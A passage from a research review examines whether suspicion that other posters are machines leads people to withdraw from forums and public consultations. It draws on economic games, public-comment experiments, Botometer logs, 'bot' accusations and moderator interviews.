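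Judges also appeared to doubt workers who said they had not used the model. They destroyed 11.5% of the bonus when workers reported non-use themselves and 9.7% when the researchers had observed it. The difference was statistically significant in the main regression, but at under two percentage points it was far smaller than the effect of heavy use. Judges saw claims of non-use mixed in with admissions of use, and Niszczota and Grützner acknowledge that this may have made judges more suspicious than they would be in other settings.

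This experiment measures hostility rather than withdrawal. The impulse that leads a judge to pay to punish a stranger might lead a forum member to report suspected bots. The targets of suspicion are more likely to withdraw. A volunteer who writes every post unaided but is repeatedly accused of using AI may decide to stop contributing, though the experiment did not follow the workers to find out.

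### Nobody could simply leave

These games are good at measuring one form of withdrawal, reduced contributions, since they record how many tokens players pay in when money is at stake. They cannot measure whether people never start, because everyone in them had already signed up for paid work. They also measure stopping poorly, as participants who leave early usually lose some or all of their pay. Volunteers on a forum can leave without losing money, so a doubt too weak to change a paid player's choices might still make a volunteer leave.

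The researchers treated dropouts mainly as a technical problem. In the experiment by Mutzner and colleagues, when one person left, the session ended for the whole group. Of the 310 people who began, 246 finished the public goods game, and many of the others probably lost their place because someone else had left. Makovi and colleagues replaced people who dropped out with bots and excluded their groups from the analysis. To check whether punishment had driven people out, they asked some of those who left for their reasons, which included lost connections and being away from the keyboard.

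The games are also short and anonymous. Players meet once or for a few dozen rounds, so they cannot build the reputations that might reassure suspicious forum members. They also don't spend months reading posts of doubtful origin, which might wear forum members down. Makovi and colleagues point out that people who often take part in online studies may expect deception and assume that partners labeled human are machines. That would shrink the measured difference between the two labels and make a real effect harder to detect.

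Evidence about how people choose partners is more relevant to the decision to join a forum. *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* cites earlier work in which people negotiating to form teams offered less to potential machine partners than to potential human ones. Those people were deciding how much to offer a known machine, whereas a potential forum member decides whether to join a group that may include machines. An optional public goods game would test that decision more directly. Players would choose before each round whether to take part or accept a small fixed payment instead, and the researchers would tell a random half of them that some of the other players might be bots.

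## Experiments on public comment and deliberation

Some experiments use a proposed regulation, a citizens' discussion or a comment thread instead of the tokens and payoffs of economic games. These tasks are much closer to real oversight, but several of the experiments asked people what they would do rather than observing what they did.

### Duplicated comments on a gun rule

The most direct test of whether inauthentic input discourages public comment comes from Andreu Perez, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *Public Segmentation and the Impact of AI Use in E-Rulemaking*. They recruited 149 Americans online for one experiment and 250 for another. Everyone read a shortened version of a real proposal to change the federal definition of a firearms dealer, followed by public comments. A randomly chosen group saw comments that were all different. The others saw opinion spam (mass comments whose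 source or purpose is hidden), in this case repeated copies of the same texts, some for gun control and some against.

Before continuing, participants had to answer questions showing that they had noticed whether the comments included spam, so overlooking it could not explain any lack of effect. They then rated their intention to use Regulations.gov, the government's commenting website, on a five-point scale.

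Andreu Perez and colleagues predicted that spam would discourage the most involved people more than others. They classed participants as passive, aware or active, based on how serious each participant thought the issue of gun ownership was, how much it concerned them, and what obstacles they saw to acting on it. Spam did not significantly affect intentions in either experiment, and its effect did not differ significantly between the three groups.

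Intention differed greatly by prior involvement. In the first experiment, it averaged 2.19 among passive people, 2.76 among aware people and 3.71 among active people, and the second experiment produced a similar pattern. The researchers measured involvement rather than assigning it at random, so other differences between these people may explain part of the gap.

In the second experiment, the researchers also told participants that agency staff, AI or both would screen the comments. This made no significant difference to intentions either.

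### How large a drop the experiments could have missed

At the usual 5% significance level, the smallest drop that an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

2.8 × SD × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂),

where SD is the standard deviation of people's answers, and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups. The table applies this to the published figures. The row for active people assumes that they were split between the spam and no-spam groups in the same proportions as everyone else.

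| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| People who saw no spam | 62 | 124 |
| People who saw spam | 87 | 126 |
| Standard deviation of intention | 1.27 | 1.22 |
| Smallest drop with an 80% chance of detection | 0.59 points | 0.43 points |
| The same, among active people only | about 0.9 points | about 0.7 points |

The first experiment therefore had roughly a one-in-four chance of missing a drop as large as the gap between passive and aware people. If spam lowered intentions by 0.3 points, both experiments would have missed it about a third of the time. The researchers adjusted for involvement, but this improves the odds only slightly. The prediction about active people was even harder to test, because the first experiment had only 32 of them.

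Andreu Perez and colleagues did not run an equivalence test. They also did not report separate averages for people who saw spam and people who did not, so readers cannot calculate a confidence interval for the difference. The two experiments make a large drop in intentions unlikely, but a moderate one remains possible.

Jensen, one of the researchers, described the findings differently in slides for a talk, *Public Engagement on Rule Making in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. The slides report that duplicated comments discouraged "aware" people, while engaged people commented anyway and became more confrontational. They describe an experiment much like the first published one but give no figures for this result. They cover about 1,300 participants across four experiments, so they may draw on data that the article does not include. The published result deserves more weight because readers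 can check how the researchers reached it, but the discrepancy is another reason not to treat the question as settled.

### Why duplicated comments are a weak test of suspicion

The spam in these experiments may not have made anyone suspect machines. Identical comments often come from a campaign template that real supporters sign and send, and the researchers did not say that software had written any of them. But according to Jensen, language models can produce 10,000 different comments in a couple of minutes. Readers cannot filter these out by looking for copies, and may start to doubt every comment.

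The spam also came from both sides of the gun debate, so participants had little reason to think it was helping their opponents. The experiments therefore could not show whether one-sided spam would provoke people into commenting.

Andreu Perez and colleagues measured withdrawal by people's stated intention to use Regulations.gov. This is a rather general measure, because someone can intend to use the site without planning to comment on anything. The questions were adapted from research on students' intentions to use a mobile learning app.

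The prediction that spam would discourage people rested partly on two older law-journal articles. Grossman (2004) argues for regulating political spam in email inboxes. As Andreu Perez and colleagues summarise it, people resent such messages partly because they cannot opt out, but someone who reads comments on a regulation has chosen to do so. Benjamin's *Evaluating E-Rulemaking* (2006) is about public comment. Andreu Perez and colleagues credit it with finding that people gave less feedback after seeing spam, but they mention no sample or measurement behind that finding. Discouragement was therefore a plausible hypothesis, and the new experiments did not overturn any earlier experimental evidence for it.

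### The AI penalty

People report less interest in taking part when AI has an official role in running a discussion. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) reports a February 2025 survey of 1,850 adults selected to resemble the German population. Each respondent read descriptions of six tasks involved in running an online political discussion, drawn at random from a list of twelve. The descriptions attributed three of the six, chosen at random, to AI and the other three to humans. For example, some respondents read that "AI tools" could summarise contributions to give participants an overview, while others read that "human moderators" could.

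After each description, the survey asked respondents how interested they thought they would be in joining such a session if they had the chance, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Interest was 0.30 points lower when AI performed the task (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.34). Respondents also expected the discussion to be worse, by 0.29 points on a seven-point index of quality. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this drop the AI penalty.

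The penalty is small, at about 0.15 standard deviations. An effect of that size would have been about 0.19 points in the gun-rule experiments, and both would probably have missed it. The German survey could detect it because it had many more respondents, each of whom rated both kinds of description. Rating both may also have enlarged the gap by drawing attention to the contrast between AI and humans.

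The penalty depended on what people thought of AI. The published estimates imply a penalty of about 0.6 points for someone who gave AI the highest possible risk rating but was otherwise average, and no penalty for someone whose risk rating was about 2.3 out of 7, far below the average of 4.6. A consultation run by AI could therefore lose mainly people who worry about AI, which would be especially damaging if it were about AI policy.

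Respondents were particularly reluctant to have AI process information and arguments, for instance by summarising contributions. They rated AI fact-checkers about as highly as human ones.

The survey also measured only intentions, since nobody had to decide whether to attend a real session. Lack of money or time often keeps people out of politics, but household income and the number of young children at home did not predict respondents' interest. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that such constraints may matter only when people have to give up their time. The penalty might also differ when people are deciding about a real session.

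### AI as organiser and AI as fellow participant

The AI penalty measures how people react to AI that they know is organising a discussion, not their suspicion that other participants are machines. An AI organiser has some power over how contributions are used, and participants may worry that it will summarise their views badly or that no official will ever read what they wrote. When people suspect that other participants are machines, they don't know which ones, and the suspected machines have no formal power. The worry then is that fake voices will crowd out real ones. A resident might be happy for AI to summarise 4,000 comments on a bus route but give up on the consultation if she thought AI had written 3,000 of them.

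The remedies also differ, because a city can replace an AI moderator with a person more easily than it can get rid of its residents' suspicions.

Other research suggests that people can be satisfied with AI as an organiser once they have experienced it. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler and colleagues had an AI system draft statements of what a group could agree on, and participants tended to prefer these to statements written by human mediators. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch object that people in much of this research are required or paid to participate, whereas real deliberation is voluntary.

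Both results could be right, because some people may lose interest when they hear that AI will run a session but would have been satisfied if they had attended. In *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) cite Tessler and colleagues in arguing that AI could make deliberation possible for far more people, because summarising and moderating cost little for each extra participant. The AI penalty instead concerns whether those people would attend. Organisers could measure this by randomly inviting people to sessions run by AI or by humans and comparing attendance.

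### Discussions that include AI participants

In two experiments, Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025, *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*) had small groups of people in Britain discuss for ten minutes whether health care should use AI. In some groups, a bot called Alex raised arguments that nobody had yet mentioned. The second experiment, with 2,611 participants, compared groups that saw Alex labelled as an AI with groups that did not. Groups with Alex as moderator produced 8% more distinct arguments than groups without a bot when Alex was labelled as an AI, and 13% more when it was not, but the difference between the two labels was not significant. In that experiment, people also felt that they had less opportunity to contribute when the bot was present, whether or not they knew it was an AI.

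Vuk and colleagues contrast these results with the AI penalty, noting that their participants encountered a real bot rather than a hypothetical one. But the experiment provides little evidence about withdrawal, because participants had to contribute to be paid. The researchers also report that the bot had no effect on how evenly people participated, but their test could not have revealed one. They divided each person's comment count by the group's average and compared the results between conditions. Within any group, these ratios average 1, whether everyone writes equally often or one person writes everything.

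*AI-human hybrid conversations* (Chakraborty, You and Banerjee, 2026) came closer to testing suspicion. In November 2026, 221 American students discussed Thanksgiving traditions over four days for course credit. All learned beforehand that AI agents might take part. Six of the nine discussion threads included unlabeled AI agents, and the other three had only humans. In the human-only threads, 61% of the students who answered a questionnaire believed that someone in their discussion was an AI.

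Students wrote an average of 2.0 comments each in the human-only threads, and 2.0 and 2.2 in the two kinds of thread with AI. In all three conditions, slightly more than half of them posted a second time. Most students suspected AI, and many of them kept posting. However, every group received a warning, so the experiment cannot show whether students would have written more without the suspicion. Students also had to post at least once. The samples were too small to estimate even the effect of real AI participants precisely. With about 73 students per condition, the confidence interval for the difference in the share who posted again extends about 16 percentage points in either direction.

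Students who posted were also more likely to get a reply when AI agents took part. In the human-only threads, 63% of them received no reply, compared with 27% and 21% in the threads with AI. A forum member who suspects that a reply came from a machine may still prefer it to silence, which could offset some of the discouragement.

### AI as a writing aid

AI can also make it easier for people to participate. In *Whose voice counts?*, Arsenault and Kreps (2026) asked people to write mock comments on a policy proposal and let some of them use a language model. People with the model found writing easier, whatever their level of education. They did not report understanding the policy any better, and education remained the strongest predictor of understanding. Reviewers rated the AI-assisted comments higher, regardless of the writer's education.

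The model helped people at all levels of education, so it did not close the gap between them. Arsenault and Kreps argue that it could still matter most for less-educated people, if it raises their comments to the standard that policymakers take seriously. In the voting formula, such a tool lowers C, the cost of taking part, which should bring in people who were close to commenting but did not. The experiment shows that a language model makes comments easier to write and more highly rated, but it did not test whether more people would comment, because commenting was part of the task for everyone.

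The same assistance could also arouse suspicion, because a sincere comment written with a language model may read like a fake. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) reports that after a real petition website introduced an AI writing tool, users wrote better petitions with less effort, but it found no evidence that these petitions were more successful. The paper suggests three possible explanations. Readers may have recognised the style and become suspicious, which would have offset some of the benefit of better writing. The petitions may also have been no better in substance, or their writers may have felt less attached to them and promoted them less.

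### The missing experiment

None of these experiments randomly varied whether people suspected other commenters of being machines and then counted how many chose to comment. *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) describes a related gap. Theories of political expression predict that beliefs about other people's views affect willingness to speak, but researchers have rarely applied these theories to public comment periods.

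A city could run the missing experiment during a real consultation, such as one on a new bus route. Each visitor would see one of four versions of the consultation page, chosen at random.

| Version | Notice above the comment box | What it would help to measure |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | The normal rate of commenting |
| B | Many comments are copies of a template that real residents signed | The effect of repetitive comments from real people |
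| C | Machines probably wrote about a quarter of the comments | The effect of suspicion, especially in comparison with B |
| D | The notice in C, plus a promise that staff will read every comment in full | Whether suspicion discourages people because they expect officials to ignore them |

The main outcome would be whether a visitor submits a comment. The city could also record how long people spend writing and whether they return for the next consultation. Visitors would be unpaid and could leave at any time, unlike the participants in the economic games.

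The notices would have to be true, since a city that lied about its own consultation could do lasting damage to participation. That makes false suspicion harder to study. One solution is to run a second consultation in which the city has verified that every commenter is a real person. The notice could say, truthfully, that other cities have received machine-written comments. Since this consultation would have no machine comments, they could not be the cause of any drop in commenting. After it closed, the city could tell everyone that all the commenters had been real.

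The experiment would need to be much larger than the gun-rule studies. Suppose 30% of visitors normally comment and the city wants to rule out changes of five percentage points or more. If the notice has no effect, the city would need about 1,440 visitors per version to have an 80% chance of ruling out changes that large. Only about a fifth of the participants in the gun-rule studies were active people, so reaching the same precision for that group alone would take around 7,000 visitors per version, unless the city recruited directly from lists of past commenters. The city should also ask visitors whether they support the proposal before they see any notice, because a drop in comments from one side could otherwise hide an increase from the other.

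## When people become suspicious, whom they suspect and how often they are wrong

Most of the experiments so far told people that machines were, or might be, taking part. On most real sites nobody announces this, so readers have to become suspicious on their own. How often they do, and whether they suspect the right accounts, affects how many people could withdraw and which ones.

### Readers rarely suspect AI until something raises the question

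In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) asked 647 Americans to imagine receiving an email from someone called Alex. The email was a friend's thank-you note, a nanny's application, a cover letter or a colleague's feedback, depending on the scenario. ChatGPT had written all the emails, but the researchers varied what they told participants about this. Everyone then rated Alex on ten traits, such as sincerity and diligence. The researchers combined the ratings into a score on which zero is roughly the average of all participants.

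| What participants heard about the email | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Alex wrote every word | 0.39 |
| Nothing about AI | 0.43 |
| It could be Alex's own work or a chatbot's | 0.13 |
| A chatbot generated all of it | −0.94 |

People who heard nothing about AI liked Alex as much as people who believed that Alex had written every word. If they did penalize Alex by default, the 95% confidence interval limits that penalty to 0.08, about 6% of the drop when people knew a chatbot had written the email.

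Just mentioning the possibility of AI lowered the score to 0.13. If people in that group were averaging the two known cases, weighted by how likely they thought each was, they put the chance of AI at about 19%. Yet 46% of all participants said they had used a chatbot in the previous two weeks to write or edit a message.

In University of Michigan's *Most people do not realize when a personal message they receive*, Molnar reports similar results from two newer experiments with more than 1,300 people. Heavy users of AI were no more sceptical by default than people who never used it, according to the reprint at AM 920 The Answer, so familiarity with AI doesn't seem to make readers suspicious. However, all these participants were judging personal messages, and they might be warier of an anonymous stranger on a forum.

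The result was much the same for social media posts. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) showed 214 LinkedIn users one human-written post and three that AI had reworked, without mentioning AI. Trust in the two kinds of post differed by 0.016 on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval −0.093 to 0.125).

Undetected AI can make readers more trusting. In Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues' *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), readers judged paragraphs of political opinion without knowing which ones AI had helped to write. They rated the writers who had used AI as more competent. Another 8,798 readers trusted AI-assisted writers more when AI had done more to change how those writers came across. A consultation could therefore receive many AI-written comments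 without its readers becoming more suspicious.

### Mixed settings and labels

A well-known 2019 experiment suggested that suspicion spreads where humans and machines mix. Jakesch and colleagues showed people Airbnb profiles, all written by humans, and described some as the work of AI. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) explains that this description lowered trust only when participants believed they were looking at a mixture of human-written and AI-written profiles. Jakesch and colleagues called this the Replicant Effect.

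Later findings are less consistent. Joos and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which labelling text as AI-generated did not significantly affect its credibility, and a 2026 experiment in which AI-altered video reduced trust most when it appeared alongside unaltered video. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) used a probability sample of British adults and found that an AI label made an article seem less accurate but had limited effects beyond that. Joos and colleagues suggest that the Replicant Effect appears only when readers are asking who wrote a text, which their participants had little reason to do.

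Exposing some of the fakes on a site could make people suspicious of the rest of its content. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, tested something close to this with 877 German Instagram users. Each saw twelve mock Instagram posts, half with genuine news photographs and half with images that AI had generated or altered. For two-thirds of the participants, three of the six AI images carried a label reading either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Participants then said whether they thought each pictured event had really happened.

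Either label reduced belief in the image that carried it by just under 0.3 standard deviations. Seeing some fakes labelled raised belief in the unlabelled images by 0.057 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.014 to 0.100), perhaps because people assumed that any fake would have a label. Pawelczyk and colleagues found this increase mainly for genuine photographs, but their sample was too small to show that the increase differed between genuine photographs and unlabelled AI images.

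*Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes an experiment that found a similar side effect, in which labels on AI images made people more receptive to false claims illustrated with human-made images. Both results concern whether people believe what pictures show. A forum member who reads a rumour about bots has no labels to separate the suspect posts from the rest, so the rumour could still make the member doubt all of them.

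### Disliked work attracts suspicion

When readers do wonder about a work's origin, their opinion of its quality seems to influence the answer. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) found that people looking at unlabelled art tended to think humans had made the works they liked, whether or not this was true. The data cannot show whether people attribute a picture to a human because they like it, or like it because they think a human made it.

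In *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Dibia (2026) examined 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers. Suspicion of AI authorship featured prominently in 4.4% of them. The share was 35.1% for books about generative AI (13 of only 37 reviews) and at most 6% in every other category. Complaints about shallow content were also more common in the reviews that raised this suspicion than in other critical reviews.

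Some reviewers had evidence, such as chatbot replies left in the text or an author who appeared not to exist. Others used "AI-generated" to mean formulaic. A public comment could attract the same complaint if it sounds formulaic because its writer is inexperienced or used a campaign template.

### How often readers are wrong

After the trust ratings, Joos and colleagues showed participants the same posts again and asked whether a human had written each one without AI. Participants labeled 43% of the AI-altered posts and 22% of the human-written posts as AI. They usually assumed a human had written the post when they were unsure.

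The share of suspicions that are wrong also depends on how common AI text is. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) searched 51 Reddit communities for machine-generated text posted from 2022 to 2024. It found little overall, with peaks of up to 9% in some communities in some months. The paper calls this estimate very conservative, and the share of AI text has probably grown since then. The table shows what would happen if readers everywhere made errors at the rates in the LinkedIn experiment.

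| Share of posts that involve AI | Share of suspected posts that a human wrote unaided |
|---|---|
| 2% | 96% |
| 9% | 84% |
| 25% | 61% |
| 50% | 34% |

On a site with little AI text, most suspicions would be false even if readers were somewhat better than chance. This estimate is only illustrative because the error rates come from six original posts and their AI-altered versions. Participants also had to judge every post, whereas forum members mostly comment on the few they find odd. Some readers are much better at identifying AI text. Dibia cites research in which people who used language models for writing every day identified AI-generated non-fiction with high accuracy.

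### A million bot checks on Twitter

In *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?*, Elmas (2026) studied people who had become suspicious without prompting from a researcher. Elmas used the logs of Botometer, a free Indiana University service that scored Twitter accounts from 0 (human-like) to 1 (bot-like) based on their posts, timing and contacts, and treated each look-up as a sign of suspicion.

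Researchers and automated scripts made most of the 251 million queries between September 2020 and June 2023. Elmas excluded anyone who had ever made more than 500 queries in a day. Elmas also excluded anyone who had made more than ten queries and typically left less than ten seconds between them, which is too little time to read the results. Elmas counted repeated look-ups of an account by the same person on the same day as one. This left about 1.18 million checks of 834,749 accounts.

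The accounts that people checked did not fit the popular image of a bot. Their median age was almost four years, compared with two years for a sample of active accounts, and they had about four times as many followers. Only 4.4% were 30 days old or younger, compared with 9.2% of the comparison sample. Usernames ending in a long string of digits, which many people regard as a sign of a bot, were only slightly more common among the checked accounts (9.6% against 8.8%).

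Political, promotional and cryptocurrency content was more common among accounts that people checked with Botometer. Users rarely checked fans of Korean pop music, although these fans post a great deal and often repeat themselves. This may mean that people suspect accounts for what they promote rather than for behaving like machines. However, Botometer's users mostly looked up English-language accounts, so they may have seen few posts by these fans.

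Publicity seems to have drawn suspicion to some accounts. The largest one-day spike in checks was for Elon Musk's account, which 217 people checked on 5 August 2022, during his legal dispute with Twitter over how many of its accounts were bots. That October, Musk blamed a "bot attack" when a poll turned against his peace proposal for Ukraine. Less than three weeks later, checks of Ukrainian- and Russian-language political accounts surged.

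Overall, suspicion was only loosely linked to publicity about bots. People ran more Botometer checks in months when more people searched Google for "twitter bots" (a correlation of 0.41), but month-to-month changes in the two were unrelated (−0.04). If suspicion depended mainly on how much people were hearing about bots, checks and searches should have risen and fallen together more closely.

People checked clearly human-like accounts about twice as often as clearly bot-like ones. Botometer scored 31.5% of the checked accounts at 0.2 or less (human-like) and 16.5% at 0.8 or more (bot-like), with the rest in between. The 31.5% is not an error rate, because Botometer makes mistakes and people may check an account without believing it is a bot.

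Suspicion was better founded when several people shared it. Accounts that at least five people checked on a single day had a median score of 0.63, compared with 0.35 for all checked accounts.

### Why checked accounts disappeared more often

Elmas then looked for the checked accounts in an archive containing about 1% of all public tweets. Of 367,244 accounts that had appeared there in the 90 days before their first check, 17.1% did not appear between 14 and 104 days after it. Elmas left out the first two weeks because people tend to check accounts during bursts of activity.

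The control group consisted of accounts that people would eventually check, but not for at least another 120 days. Ordinary accounts would have made a poor comparison because they post less and so appear in the archive less often. Of the control accounts, 14.3% disappeared. When Elmas gave the control group the same mix of activity levels as the checked accounts, this figure fell to 12.3%, which widened the gap between the two groups.

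Elmas describes this as an association between suspicion and "withdrawal from the conversation", but does not claim that suspicion caused the withdrawal. The checks were private, so account owners would not have known about them unless somebody also accused them in public. Some of the accounts really were bots, and whatever made people suspicious may also have led Twitter to act. The share of accounts that disappeared rose with the bot score, from 13.5% in the lowest quarter to 19.8% in the highest.

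Absence from a 1% sample also doesn't mean someone has left. When Elmas looked up 5,000 of the accounts in August 2026, Twitter had suspended 11.0% of those that had disappeared from the sample and 13.3% of those that had not.

The control group may also exaggerate the gap. People mostly check active accounts, so an account that fell silent for good would seldom receive its first check months later. The control group would therefore contain few such accounts, and its disappearance rate would be lower even if checks had no connection with leaving.

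The study also followed only the checked accounts and not the people who checked them, so it cannot show whether people who suspected bots later used Twitter less.

### "Bot" as an insult

Public accusations are a less reliable sign of real suspicion than private checks. In *You are a Bot!*, Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner (2023) collected English-language Twitter replies from 2007 to 2022 that contained the word "bot", and used a language model to identify more than nine million accusations among them. Accusations made up an average of 17% of these replies per year before 2017 and 46% from 2017 on.

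The meaning of "bot" also changed. Up to 2016, accusers used it in similar contexts to "software" and "script", and their targets were often accounts that posted the same greeting repeatedly. From 2017, the words used in the most similar contexts included "troll", "idiot" and "moron". By 2021, thirteen of the twenty largest groups of posts that drew accusations were about political topics, such as vaccines and elections.

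In a sample of 2,670 exchanges between American users, the accuser was most often left-leaning and the accused right-leaning. Left-leaning users also accused one another, while right-leaning users seldom did. The accused accounts had much lower Botometer scores from 2017 onwards than before, and most looked more human than automated.

An accusation was not much more credible when more people made it. The correlation between an account's bot score and its number of accusers was 0.23 before 2017 and 0.08 afterwards. Someone who checks an account privately presumably wants to know whether it is a bot, but someone who calls an opponent a bot may only want to discredit them. Counting accusations would therefore overstate how many people sincerely believe they are dealing with bots.

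### Who bears false accusations

*Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (2024) uses the term "perceptual harms" for the damage people suffer when others suspect them of using AI, whether or not they did. Such suspicion may affect some groups more than others.

Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, investigated complaints that autistic people are often accused of using AI to write. They ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through a detector that OpenAI released in 2019. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums. After adjustment for length and other features, the odds of a flag were 25% higher for the autism forums. When they cut longer posts to exactly 300 words, the odds were 50% higher.

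The absolute difference is small, about four extra flags per thousand posts. The detector was built to recognise GPT-2, a much older language model, and AI may have written some of the flagged posts. Most importantly, Chambers and Kelley tested software, so their results do not show that human readers misjudge autistic writers. Their only evidence of that is individual accounts, such as that of a professor whose emails someone mistook for AI output.

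In a 2023 survey, 10% of American teenagers said that someone had falsely accused them of using AI for schoolwork. Black teenagers reported this twice as often as white and Latino teenagers. These figures are self-reported, and pupils are less free to leave a classroom than volunteers are to leave a forum.

### Two routes to withdrawal

Suspicion could drive away forum members who suspect others, or those who are wrongly suspected. The evidence about the first group is better because experiments have tested it. So far, neither the economic games nor the public comment experiments have shown that merely suspecting machine involvement lowers people's cooperation or their stated intention to take part, though the comment experiments could have missed a moderate drop.

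The Twitter data are strong evidence that accusations are common and often target accounts that look human, but they do not show what people did after being falsely accused. In about a third of the nine million cases, the post that drew the accusation or the account behind it was gone by the time Assenmacher and colleagues collected their data. They did not compare this share with that for similar posts that drew no accusation, so the figure cannot show that accusations drove anyone away. They call for research on how accusations affect individuals.

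Some people object when they are suspected of being bots. Botometer let visitors give their opinion of an account, and 3,528 of 5,710 responses said the account was human. In about a third of the explanations for that answer, people were vouching for their own accounts. Anyone who had already given up on Twitter would have had little reason to respond, so these responses don't show how often people leave without objecting.

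Researchers could test this with the existing data by comparing how often people posted in the months after being called a bot with how often others posted after an equally hostile reply that didn't use the word. Without the second group, they could not separate the effect of the accusation from that of ordinary abuse.

Even a few suspicious people could affect many others. One Twitter user accused 747 accounts. If accused people leave, one political side could lose more participants than the other, because so many accusations cross political lines.

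## Surveys and interviews with members and moderators

Logs of bot checks and accusations do not record why people stop contributing to a site. Several groups of researchers have asked members and moderators how AI-generated content affects them.

### Members of question-and-answer sites

*The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* reports a survey about sites where people answer one another's questions, such as Reddit, the programming site Stack Overflow and the Chinese site Zhihu. Over six weeks, the researchers advertised the 50-question survey, in English and Chinese, on Zhihu, Reddit and a survey-exchange website, and on flyers at their institution. They kept 217 responses, 123 of them from Asia.

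More than half of the respondents preferred to avoid AI-generated material in posts and worried that its spread makes users less motivated to take part. The paper paraphrases these questions ambiguously. "Avoiding" AI material could mean not reading it or not using it in one's own posts. The question about motivation seems to concern users in general, so respondents could agree without having lost any motivation themselves.

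About half of the respondents said they ignored posts they suspected of being AI-generated. People who do this may still contribute elsewhere on the site, but if their suspicion is wrong, a real person may get no answer.

Respondents also rated how much they took part before and after generative AI appeared. Average ratings fell from 3.37 to 2.48 for commenting, from 3.78 to 3.18 for asking questions, and from 3.25 to 2.99 for answering them. All three drops were statistically significant, but the ratings rely on respondents' memory, and many people lose interest in a site over time anyway.

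Comments fell more than questions did. If people were only replacing the site with chatbots, questions should have fallen most, because a chatbot replaces asking more directly than commenting. But fewer questions also leave less to comment on, so the pattern does not isolate the effect of suspicion either.

The researchers then interviewed 11 people, most of them in Asia. Some described turning away from a discussion or a site, but their reasons were quite different.

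| What interviewees described | Cause it fits best |
|---|---|
| Muting topics full of AI spam: "I'd rather not engage than police threads" | Congestion |
| Seeing little reason not to ask a chatbot directly, since they couldn't tell whether people or AI had written the answers | Suspicion leading to substitution |
| Clicking away when members fight over who used AI | Accusations between members |
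| Moving to smaller specialist groups because "They still feel human" | Suspicion, or a preference for small groups |
| Feeling betrayed because a platform sold users' content | Anger at the platform |

The first two accounts overlap, since the person who muted the spam-filled topics was also one of the two who saw little reason not to use a chatbot. Asking people for their reasons therefore does not cleanly separate suspicion from congestion, even within one person. The second account also shows how suspicion could go unnoticed in activity records, because a member who switches to a chatbot out of doubt looks the same there as one who switches for speed.

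The people in the first three accounts mainly read these sites, so the sites may have lost few contributions from them. The person who moved to smaller groups did contribute, but the move was a loss only to the site they left.

### Volunteers in mental health forums

The *PeerPen* study asked 15 adults in the United States, 12 of them aged 19 to 24, to reply to real posts from mental health forums. An AI tool could draft their replies or suggest changes. The researchers recruited participants through Reddit forums whose moderators agreed, and through their own Instagram and LinkedIn accounts. Each session lasted about an hour and included questions about authenticity, trust and the use of AI in such forums.

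Two participants raised the fear of "authorship spillover", or doubt about replies that people wrote unaided. One worried that people would wonder, "Am I talking to a person, or just a bot?" The other also said the tool would make her more comfortable replying to distressing posts. *PeerPen* quotes neither saying that such doubts would make them write less.

The tool might increase participation for some people. Eight of the 15 mainly observed these forums, which they attributed to discomfort with writing supportive replies. If the tool helped them start replying while its reputation discouraged others, the number of replies could stay the same even as trust fell.

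Another participant, who moderates a forum, feared that a person in crisis would feel worse if they learned that a reply came from AI. But the participants were acting as helpers, and the researchers acknowledge that their study provides no direct evidence of how people seeking support would react.

### How moderators look for AI text

For *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing*, Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman (2023) interviewed 15 volunteer moderators of Reddit communities (subreddits). They sought out subreddits that restricted AI, wrote to the moderators of 60 of them, and found other participants through referrals and social media. The interviews took place in the summer of 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release. The guiding questions included what AI-generated content the moderators were seeing, how they identified it and what concerned them about it.

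Twelve moderators looked for telltale wording or other patterns in a post. Six checked the account for signs such as a sudden change in writing style. Four looked for posts that departed from their community's usual style, and four looked for factual errors. Six pasted posts into AI detectors, although moderators generally knew these were unreliable. One moderator of r/WritingPrompts, a creative-writing forum, found that a detector flagged every poem.

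Most participants were confident in their methods and unaware that the methods might be biased. Lloyd and colleagues warn that they could work against newcomers and people writing in a second language. Both groups are likely to depart from a community's usual style for innocent reasons.

### What it costs them and what they fear

Three of the 15 moderators said that AI content had increased their workload. A moderator of r/AskHistorians, where experts answer history questions, pointed out that people can post generated text in moments, while a moderator has to read all of it. Moderators also worry about banning a real person by mistake. On r/explainlikeimfive, which offers simple explanations of difficult subjects, they sometimes watch an account for a while before deciding whether to ban it.

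Moderators have to investigate a post they suspect is AI-generated even if a person wrote it. Suspicion can therefore create extra sorting work even when there are few machine-made posts, which makes congestion and suspicion still harder to separate.

Ten moderators feared that AI would harm relationships in their communities, nine complained about the quality of AI content, and eight described malicious uses such as spam. Two comments relate more directly to members withdrawing. A moderator of r/Eldenring, a video-game forum, said that low-effort AI posts could discourage people from posting original work. A moderator of a political subreddit said that the mere possibility of AI led members to accuse one another of using it. Moderators cannot easily tell why a member has stopped posting, though they can see accusations and deleted posts.

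These interviews are more than three years old. Lloyd and colleagues rated both moderators from r/changemyview, a subreddit where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion, as having low concern. Members of the subreddit were later outraged to learn that researchers had been posting undisclosed AI content there.

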